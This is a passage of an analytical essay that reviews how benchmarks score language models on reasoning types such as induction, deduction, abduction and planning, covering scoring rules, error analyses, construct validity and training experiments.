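- Quality: the average number of times each proposed hypothesis is needed to prove the observations, divided by the same average for the hidden facts. If any observation remains unexplained, quality is 0.

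An example with real animals shows how quality is calculated. The hidden facts are that Fae is a tiger, all mammals are hairy, and all rodents are mammals, and proving the observations uses each fact three times. A model gives the first two correctly but replaces the third with "all rats are mammals" (used twice) and "all squirrels are mammals" (used once). It also adds "all cats are hairy" (used once). Its five hypotheses are used 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 10 times, an average of 2. The average for the hidden facts is 3, so the quality is 2/3, or 0.67.

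The choice of scoring rule makes a large difference. With one hidden fact and the simplest tree, all the models scored above 80 per cent on both kinds of accuracy. With several hidden facts, most models fell from above 80 per cent to below 50 when the tree went from one level of categories to two. At four levels, every model explained all the observations in at least 20 per cent of puzzles, but strong accuracy and quality were extremely low. GPT-5.4 and o3 outperformed the older models and had close to perfect weak accuracy on the shallower trees, though their strong accuracy was clearly lower. Unnecessary hypotheses were the most common error at every depth.

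Weak accuracy is too lenient to use alone, because a model can satisfy it by repeating the observations as hypotheses. Strong accuracy can be too strict. In one published puzzle, Sharon, Raymond and Nicole are gergits, all three are moderate, and every gergit is a dalpist. The expected hypothesis is "every gergit is moderate". The hypothesis "every dalpist is moderate" explains the same three observations, and nothing in the puzzle contradicts it, but it counts as wrong under strong accuracy.

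It gets full marks for quality, since it too is one hypothesis used three times. That score is arguably too high, because the evidence concerns only gergits. The formula penalises extra hypotheses but not hypotheses that go further than the evidence requires.

To check the formula against human judgement, Sun and Saparov asked three people to pick the best of three candidate answers to each of 100 puzzles. The formula's choice matched the majority's 79 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for a rule based on length and 33 per cent for chance. The instructions asked people to prefer concise explanations, so the result confirms that the formula captures conciseness better than length does. It is weaker evidence that people consider conciseness the main virtue of an explanation.

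Another approach is to ask for all the hypotheses that fit. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HypoSpace*, use problems small enough for a program to list every valid answer, such as all the networks of causes that are consistent with a set of experiments. The model makes as many proposals as there are valid answers, and gets three scores:

- Validity: valid proposals / all proposals.
- Uniqueness: proposals that differ from earlier ones / all proposals.
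- Recovery: different valid proposals / all valid answers.

On causal problems with 160 valid answers, every answer proposed by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 was valid. But because the models repeated themselves, they found 71, 72 and 58 per cent of the valid answers, respectively. A test that accepted any valid answer would have given all three a perfect score.

Chen and colleagues interpret low recovery as a failure to explore, but how bad GPT-5's 71 per cent is depends on whether the model could see its earlier proposals. The paper calls the proposals independent samples in one place and describes the model as having their history in another. If the model had the history, repeating a proposal was a plain mistake. If it didn't, GPT-5 did better than chance, since 160 random draws with replacement from 160 answers would find only about 63 per cent of them (1 − (159/160)¹⁶⁰).

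The right scoring rule depends on what the test is for. Recovery suits a test of thinking up explanations, and strong accuracy suits a test where the evidence leaves a single answer. For hidden rules, the designer can avoid comparing wordings by testing the model's rule on new cases, as the *Absolute Zero* system does with programs. In all of these tests, the designer should tell the model whether to give one explanation, the simplest one or as many as it can find.

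### What failed games show

Scores show how often a model fails but not why. Li and colleagues sorted the errors in their random sample of 50 failed games into five kinds. For each example game, the table compares the reasoning type they link to it with the type that best describes the error.

| Kind of failure | Example | Type linked to the game | Type that fits the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking collapse | Reasons about the old password after it has changed | Abduction | Deduction, or none (keeping track) |
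| Hasty generalisation | Tests two buttons and makes an assumption about the others | Deduction | Induction |
| Greedy and myopic planning | Makes a tempting move that allows a counter-attack | Planning | Planning |
| Inefficient exploration | Asks overlapping questions about the impostors | Induction | Planning |
| Logical constraint violation | Moves a knight to (9, 9) on an eight-by-eight board | Planning | Deduction, or none (carelessness) |

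Of these errors, only the short-sighted planning is in the type of reasoning its game is meant to test. The others suggest that a low score for one type can come from errors in another type, or from errors that could spoil any long task. For instance, losing track of what has changed would hurt a model as much in Blocksworld as in Password Breaker.

The review is too small and too loosely documented to show how common each kind of failure is. Li and colleagues give no counts, and don't report whether a second person would have sorted the failures the same way. Even with counts, an error found in 10 of 50 games could make up from 11 to 33 per cent of failures in general. At least one example also seems to be invented. It describes a model in Knight Battle capturing a piece and then suffering a counter-attack, but each side has only one piece, and capturing it wins the game.

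Anyone repeating the exercise should first exclude the games that even a perfect player would probably lose. In the 12-player version of Find the Impostors with a limit of 10 turns, a perfect player would lose at least 85 per cent of the time, so it would be unfair to blame those losses on inefficient exploration.

### What to report

For each game and difficulty, a report of results should state:

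- the number of instances and runs, and the success rate at each turn limit, with its margin of error;
- what a player without skill would score, and the ceiling if the turn limit imposes one;
- what counts as an invalid move, what it costs, and how many games the model lost that way;
- how the opponent chooses its moves, and how draws count;
- which answers count as correct when several fit the evidence;
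- the exact model, its reasoning setting and the full prompt.

Most of this fits in a few lines, as in this entry for an imaginary model: "The model played 30 instances of Find the Impostors in one run, with 12 players and 15 turns. It won 18 (60 per cent; 95 per cent interval 42 to 75). Guessing alone would win 0.4 per cent, and the ceiling is 100 per cent. Malformed messages used up a turn and occurred in 3 of the 12 lost games."

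## Checking whether type scores measure different abilities

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. A model's score on games labelled "induction" might instead depend on how well it follows instructions, keeps track of a long exchange or solves hard problems in general. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed two checks that are still standard. Scores on different tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

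The usual measure of agreement between two tests is the correlation between their scores across test-takers, which are models in the case of a benchmark. The correlation is 1 if the scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 if they are unrelated.

A gap between average scores on two types of reasoning does not by itself show that they measure different abilities. Suppose three models score 90, 80 and 70 per cent on deduction and 50, 40 and 30 per cent on abduction. Each model scores 40 points lower on abduction, but the correlation is exactly 1, so its abduction score can be worked out from its deduction score. Similarly, high jumpers clear 1.2 metres more often than 1.8 metres, but the higher bar does not test a second ability. Evidence for separate abilities has to come from models ranking differently on different types.

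### The best case for separate scores

In MTR-Bench, some models rank differently from one class of games to another. The table shows success rates on the easy, medium and hard games of each class, averaged over the three turn limits.

| Model | Information Probing ("induction") | Dynamic Adaptation ("abduction") | State Operation ("deduction") | Strategic Gaming ("planning") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
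| o3-mini | 60.3 / 41.6 / 28.2 | 40.3 / 24.2 / 17.1 | 38.6 / 27.0 / 20.2 | 85.0 / 74.4 / 59.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.2 / 25.0 / 11.1 | 34.6 / 23.1 / 15.2 | 47.7 / 38.6 / 32.8 | 73.0 / 62.7 / 57.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 53.6 / 28.2 / 19.0 | 38.3 / 20.4 / 12.0 | 36.7 / 29.9 / 25.3 | 70.0 / 56.3 / 46.0 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 54.6 / 38.7 / 26.4 | 36.0 / 25.8 / 20.3 | 22.2 / 15.3 / 13.3 | 77.0 / 65.0 / 56.3 |
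| GPT-4o | 29.1 / 10.6 / 6.9 | 22.9 / 11.6 / 7.0 | 19.7 / 15.1 / 11.6 | 42.2 / 30.6 / 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.4 / 11.4 / 3.7 | 18.3 / 9.3 / 6.2 | 9.7 / 6.0 / 4.9 | 22.7 / 10.0 / 8.3 |

On the easy "inductive" games, o3-mini leads R1 by 60.33 to 39.22 per cent, but on the easy "deductive" games it trails by 38.61 to 47.67. Each score covers 300 instances, so the standard error of the difference between two models is about 4 points. The same reversal appears at the medium and hard levels, which also makes luck with the instances an unlikely explanation. A user who chose a model for State Operation problems by the overall averages on easy games, 56 per cent for o3-mini and 49 for R1, would pick the wrong one.

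The reversal shows that success in the two classes of games depends on somewhat different things, though these may not be induction and deduction. Li and colleagues suggest another explanation, that feedback in Dynamic Adaptation and State Operation is harder to interpret. The number of turns allowed also matters. With only five, o3-mini has no clear lead, and it gains most from extra turns in Information Probing, where short limits can make a game unwinnable. Many of the labels are also doubtful, since the "inductive" games have no general rule to infer and several "deductive" ones do.

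Across all 25 models in the published results, the easy scores for the four classes have these correlations:

| | "Induction" | "Abduction" | "Deduction" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Abduction" | 0.94 | | |
| "Deduction" | 0.75 | 0.86 | |
| "Planning" | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

The models rank in almost the same order on the "inductive" and "abductive" games, so reporting both scores adds little. A single dimension of overall strength (the first principal component) accounts for about 89 per cent of the variation in the four scores.

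That figure partly reflects the wide range of model sizes, from 1.5 billion parameters to several hundred billion. Nearly any two tests would correlate across such a range, just as reading and arithmetic scores would among people aged five to twenty. Comparing only strong models is more informative. Among the six with the best easy averages, the correlation between "induction" and "deduction" drops to 0.34, but mostly because of R1. Without R1, the correlation among the other five is 0.84, so the best evidence for separate scores depends largely on one unusual model.

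Random error can also make two abilities look more distinct than they are. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the reliability of the two tests:

corrected r = r / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that isn't random error. If the choice of instances is the only source of error, reliability is about 0.98 for the easy "inductive" game and 0.97 for the easy "deductive" one. Correcting for unreliability therefore raises the correlation only from 0.75 to 0.77. The small number of models, 25, is a bigger problem, because the 95 per cent interval around 0.75 runs from about 0.50 to 0.88.

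Class averages can't show whether scores on the ten games within a class are correlated. Someone with the results for each game could check this by comparing the average correlation between games in the same class with the average between games in different classes. If the two averages were about equal, the classes would group related games no better than random assignment would.

### Why benchmarks disagree about deduction

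Li and colleagues consider current models weak at deduction, but Fan and colleagues found it to be the strongest type. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that models were better at deduction than abduction. Differences in the models, tasks or labels could explain the disagreement.

Zhu and colleagues generate stories in which people own, lend, sell, break and repair objects and are also related to one another. Each story can supply questions of four types. These examples are simplified:

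| Type | Subject | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Objects | Ann owns a ball. She lends it to Ben, gets it back and sells it to Carl. Who owns it now? | Carl |
| Abduction | Objects | Ann owns a ball. Something is missing from the story here. Then Carl gives the ball to Dana. What is missing? | Ann gave or sold the ball to Carl |
| Induction | Family | Pat is the sister of Lee, who is the father of Sam, so Pat is Sam's aunt. Kim is the sister of Max, who is the father of Joy. What is Kim to Joy? | Aunt |
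| Analogy | Family | Pat is to Sam as Kim is to whom? | Joy |

GPT-5.4 scored 0.827 on deduction, 0.743 on induction, 0.617 on analogy and 0.265 on abduction. It is the only model that both Zhu and Fan and colleagues tested, and both found that it did better on deduction than on induction and worst on abduction.

Six models appear in both MTR-Bench and the story benchmark, so their results show what happens when the models stay the same.

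| Model | MTR-Bench "deduction" (easy) | MTR-Bench "abduction" (easy) | Stories: deduction | Stories: abduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47.7% | 34.6% | 61.5% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23.7% | 19.7% | 43.0% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 14.8% | 23.2% | 14.5% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.7% | 18.3% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 7.1% | 10.5% | 25.6% | 7.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.7% | 0.4% | 18.0% | 1.5% |

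All six models did better on deduction than on abduction in the stories, but only three did in MTR-Bench. The choice of models therefore can't fully explain the disagreement, and much of it must come from the tasks and labels. To win a "deductive" game in MTR-Bench, a model usually has to discover how the controls work, which it never has to do in the stories. The comparisons also differ, because Li and colleagues contrast deduction mainly with induction, while the large gap in the stories is between deduction and abduction. The stories show no clear difference between deduction and induction, with 10 of 18 outside models better at deduction and 8 better at induction.

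The claim that models are weak at deduction also doesn't hold for every model in MTR-Bench. At the easy level, 21 of the 25 models did worse on the "deductive" games than on the "inductive" ones, but R1 did better on the "deductive" games at all three levels of difficulty.

The six shared models also allow rough versions of both of Campbell and Fiske's checks. The table shows the correlation between each MTR-Bench score and each story score.

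| | Stories: deduction | Stories: induction | Stories: abduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR-Bench "deduction" | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| MTR-Bench "induction" | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| MTR-Bench "abduction" | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

If the type scores measure different abilities, the correlations should be highest on the diagonal, where the labels match. They are for deduction and induction, which is better than expected given how doubtful the labels are. But the story score for abduction correlates about equally with all three MTR-Bench scores.

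Six models are far too few to make these correlations reliable. The 95 per cent interval around 0.48 runs from about −0.5 to 0.9, and leaving out Qwen2.5-72B raises that correlation to 0.78. A simpler explanation for the 0.92 is that the "deduction" tasks in both benchmarks involve tracking something that changes step by step, such as a position in a maze or the owner of a ball. A model that is good at tracking would do well on both, even without a special talent for deduction.

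Planning doesn't get even this rough check, because neither Fan nor Zhu and colleagues include it.

### Training on the stories

Zhu and colleagues built their benchmark mainly to study training. Because the training data of commercial models is unknown, they trained small models, with 107 million parameters, from scratch on stories from their own generator. They varied the difficulty of the stories by depth and complexity, which together make a grid of 60 cells. Depth is the number of events that affect the object in question, from 1 to 10. Complexity has six levels, from one object and 5 to 8 people up to five objects and 18 to 25 people, with more exchanges between the people at higher levels.

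The first stage of training used 3.2 million stories from the eight easiest cells. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and a program rewards correct answers. The team ran this stage 15 times from the same starting model, each time with a different selection of cells, or "recipe". One recipe used only the eight easiest cells, others added only depth or only complexity, and one covered the whole grid. Every recipe had 220,000 problems: 140,000 on deduction, 60,000 on abduction, and 10,000 each on induction and analogy.

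For each recipe and cell, the team measured how much the second stage raised the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 128 attempts. The 15 recipes and 60 cells give up to 900 such gains for each type. If two types draw on the same skill, training that improves one should tend to improve the other in the same cell.

The two strongest correlations were between deduction and abduction, at 0.40, and between induction and analogy. Deduction and analogy were moderately correlated, and the other three pairs were weakly correlated. Zhu and colleagues explain the first correlation partly by the deductive step in abduction, since the model has to work out the state after each visible event to find where the story breaks off. They explain the second by saying that induction and analogy both rely on family relations and the rules for combining them.

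The correlations varied with the training recipe. For deduction and abduction, the correlation was 0.62 among recipes that added depth, 0.47 among those that added complexity and 0.17 among the broad mixtures. For induction and analogy, it was 0.19 among the depth recipes, 0.56 among the mixtures and 0.61 among recipes that raised depth and complexity together. If the scores reflected a fixed set of underlying abilities, the correlations should vary less. The 900 gains also come from only 15 training runs, one for each recipe, so they are much weaker evidence than 900 independent results.

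### Types that share their subject matter

The types of reasoning whose scores rise and fall together also share content: deduction and abduction are both about objects, and induction and analogy are both about families. A model that got better at tracking who has an object would improve at both object tasks, and one that got better with family relations would improve at both family tasks. So the same two pairs would appear even if the type of reasoning made no difference.

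The grid itself probably also weakens any correlation between gains on the object tasks and gains on the family tasks. Depth counts events that happen to objects, so it has little bearing on questions about family relationships. Zhu and colleagues gave the family tasks fewer training problems partly because depth and complexity affect them less. Gains on the object tasks can therefore vary across the grid in ways that gains on the family tasks can't.

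A designer could separate type from content by writing the missing combinations:

| | Objects | Families |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Follow the events and say who owns the ball | Apply a stated rule to say how two people are related |
| Induction | Work out what an invented verb does from examples: after Ann "zorps" the ball to Ben, Ann still owns it but Ben has it | Work out what an invented word for a relative means from examples |
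| Abduction | Find the missing event | Find the missing relative who would explain why Kim is Joy's aunt |

If scores for deduction about objects agreed more closely with scores for deduction about families than with scores for abduction about objects, that would be some evidence that the types measure different abilities. The opposite result would suggest that the scores depend more on content than on reasoning type.

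Invented words would also make the induction tasks a better test of induction. In the existing version, a model that has already learned the word "aunt" doesn't need the examples that show what it means. GPT-5.4 can answer by applying the definition it has learned, which is deduction. Even the small models' first stage of training included the tested family rules.

The scores of the 18 outside models offer a second check, with the same confound. The correlation is 0.90 between induction and analogy and 0.74 between deduction and abduction, the two pairs that share content. For the four pairs with different content, correlations range from 0.59 (deduction and induction) to 0.72 (abduction and analogy). The pairs that share content have higher correlations, but the difference between 0.74 and 0.72 is negligible.

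### Deduction and abduction compared

Deduction and abduction use the same stories, so content can't explain the difference that the small models showed between them. For deduction, induction and analogy, the average gain in cells outside the training recipe was about 50 to 70 per cent of the gain inside it. For abduction, scores outside the recipe fell on average. After training on a recipe that covered every cell except the eight easy ones, the model's success at abduction in the cells left out fell by 18 percentage points. Such losses were larger than the evaluation error for 6 of the 10 recipes that the team tested for them.

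This is the clearest sign in the study that two types behave differently, but there are other possible explanations. The models practised deduction more than twice as much as abduction, and the team ran each recipe only once. An experiment with equal numbers of problems of each type, repeated from several starting points, would show how much of the difference remains. Increasing model size alone didn't close the gap in scores. When the team repeated one recipe with models from 51 million to 1.02 billion parameters, deduction rose from 46.6 to 65.5 per cent and abduction from 20.7 to 33.5 per cent.

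GPT-5.4's gap of 56 points between deduction and abduction is harder to interpret, because it is a difference in level and abduction is marked more strictly. An answer counts only if the model's written steps also match the expected ones. For a story with ten events, a deductive answer needs the object's initial state and its state after each event, or 11 states in total. An abductive answer needs the states before and after each of the nine visible events, or 18 in total. A model that gets each state right 98 per cent of the time, independently, would complete the first list in 80 per cent of cases and the second in 70 per cent. That 10-point difference is noticeable but far too small to explain the whole gap.

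Some abduction questions may also have more than one good answer. Whether Ann gives Carl the ball or sells it to him, the ball's recorded state is the same afterwards. Zhu and colleagues accept equivalent descriptions of the missing event, but if "gave" doesn't count as equivalent to "sold", a model can find a good explanation and still be marked wrong. Counting how many answers marked wrong would also fill the gap in the story would show how much of the low score comes from this.

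### Training a specialist in each type

Hu and colleagues trained three specialist models, one for each of Peirce's types, and these offer more direct evidence. The natural check is to test each model on new puzzles of all three types. If the puzzles taught different abilities, each model should improve most on its own type. The size of its improvement on the other two would show how much the types share.

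The main results come instead from the mathematics, code and science tests, which are not labelled by reasoning type. These tests still allow a weaker check. If one of them requires induction, the induction specialist should score highest on it, whatever the size of the original model.

| Test | Best specialist, 7 billion parameters | Best specialist, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Deduction | Deduction and abduction (tied) |
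| AIME 1983–2024 | Abduction | Deduction |
| AIME 2024 | Induction | Deduction |
| AMC 2023 | Induction | Deduction |
| Olympiad problems | Deduction | Deduction |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | Induction | Deduction |
| GPQA (science) | Induction | Deduction and abduction (tied) |

The induction specialist was best on four tests with the smaller model and on none with the larger one. The deduction specialist was best or tied for best on every test with the larger model, but its puzzles may simply have been better practice. Many of the differences are under one point, so some of the changes between the two columns are probably noise, but these results give little evidence that particular tests need particular types of reasoning.

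Hu and colleagues merged the specialists using the weights that performed best, which were 1.0 for deduction, 0.2 for induction and 0.1 for abduction, so the merged model doesn't test the three types equally. A useful control would merge three copies trained on the deduction puzzles with different random seeds. If that worked just as well, the benefit would come from merging rather than from combining three abilities.

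### Scores pooled from several studies

*Wiring the 'Why'* compares medians across three earlier studies. It also pairs results that used the same model and method, such as GPT-4 with worked examples. In most pairs of deduction and abduction results, accuracy was high for deduction and below 50 per cent for abduction. The survey concludes that strong deduction "does not reliably imply strong abductive performance", and that abduction needs fundamentally different capabilities.

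The first conclusion is fair if it means that a high score on one test doesn't guarantee a high score on the other. The second doesn't follow, because a single ability measured by two tests of unequal difficulty could also produce a cluster of points with high deduction and low abduction. To show that the abilities are separate, the survey would have to show that the models best at deduction were not the ones best at abduction. The pairs of induction and abduction results have no clear trend, but there are fewer of them.

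Mixing datasets is a problem here too. One of the three studies takes its deduction, induction and abduction questions from the same pair of datasets, but another uses different datasets for each type. These include the bAbI puzzles about Gertrude the sheep and Greg the swan, which it labels the opposite way from Peng and colleagues. The models are also old and include Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Plotting each dataset separately, with one point per model, would show whether the rankings really differ.

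### Factor analyses and studies of people

When there are many tests, researchers use factor analysis, which identifies a few underlying dimensions that could account for all the correlations between scores. In *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023), Ryan Burnell and colleagues applied it to 29 language models and 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. This result supports reporting reasoning separately from comprehension, but not dividing reasoning further. However, the analysis could have found such a division only if the tasks included several good tests of each type of reasoning. The models also predate those that reason at length before answering.

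Psychologists have long asked the same question about people. In *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test results and identified three main reasoning factors: deductive (or "sequential"), inductive and quantitative. He grouped these closely related factors under a broader one called fluid intelligence. His work is the best precedent from human testing for scoring deduction and induction separately, but it also implies that the two scores would be strongly correlated.

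Oliver Wilhelm reported a less favourable result in a 2005 chapter, *Measuring Reasoning Ability*. He compared statistical models that divided reasoning tests into deductive and inductive with models that divided them by content into verbal, numerical and figural (shapes and diagrams). The deductive and inductive factors were practically indistinguishable, while the division by content fitted well. In people, then, a deduction test in words may have more in common with an induction test in words than with a deduction test in diagrams. The story tasks do not rule out the same pattern in language models.

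In *Are There Two Processes in Reasoning?*, Rachel Stephens, John Dunn and Brett Hayes (2018) analysed experiments in which people judged single arguments. Some judged whether the conclusion necessarily followed, and others judged whether it was plausible. The researchers compared many possible explanations of the answers, and only one of those they could test fitted all their data. According to this explanation, people assess every argument on a single scale of strength but set different thresholds for "necessary" and "plausible". A language model could work similarly, and its deduction and induction scores might then differ because it sets one threshold badly. The experiments did not ask people to come up with a rule or an explanation, so the finding applies more to tests with answer options than to open questions or games.

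The factors found in people may not appear in language models, because factors describe how the members of a particular group differ from one another, and language models differ in their own ways. Several models may share a base model and differ only in their further training, as QwQ-32B-Preview and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B do (both come from Qwen2.5-32B). A developer can also add a million deduction problems to one model's training and none to the next. Such training could create a separate deduction factor among models even though people don't have one. A factor found among the models of 2025 could also disappear once every developer trains on the same sort of problem, so the checks need repeating as the models change.
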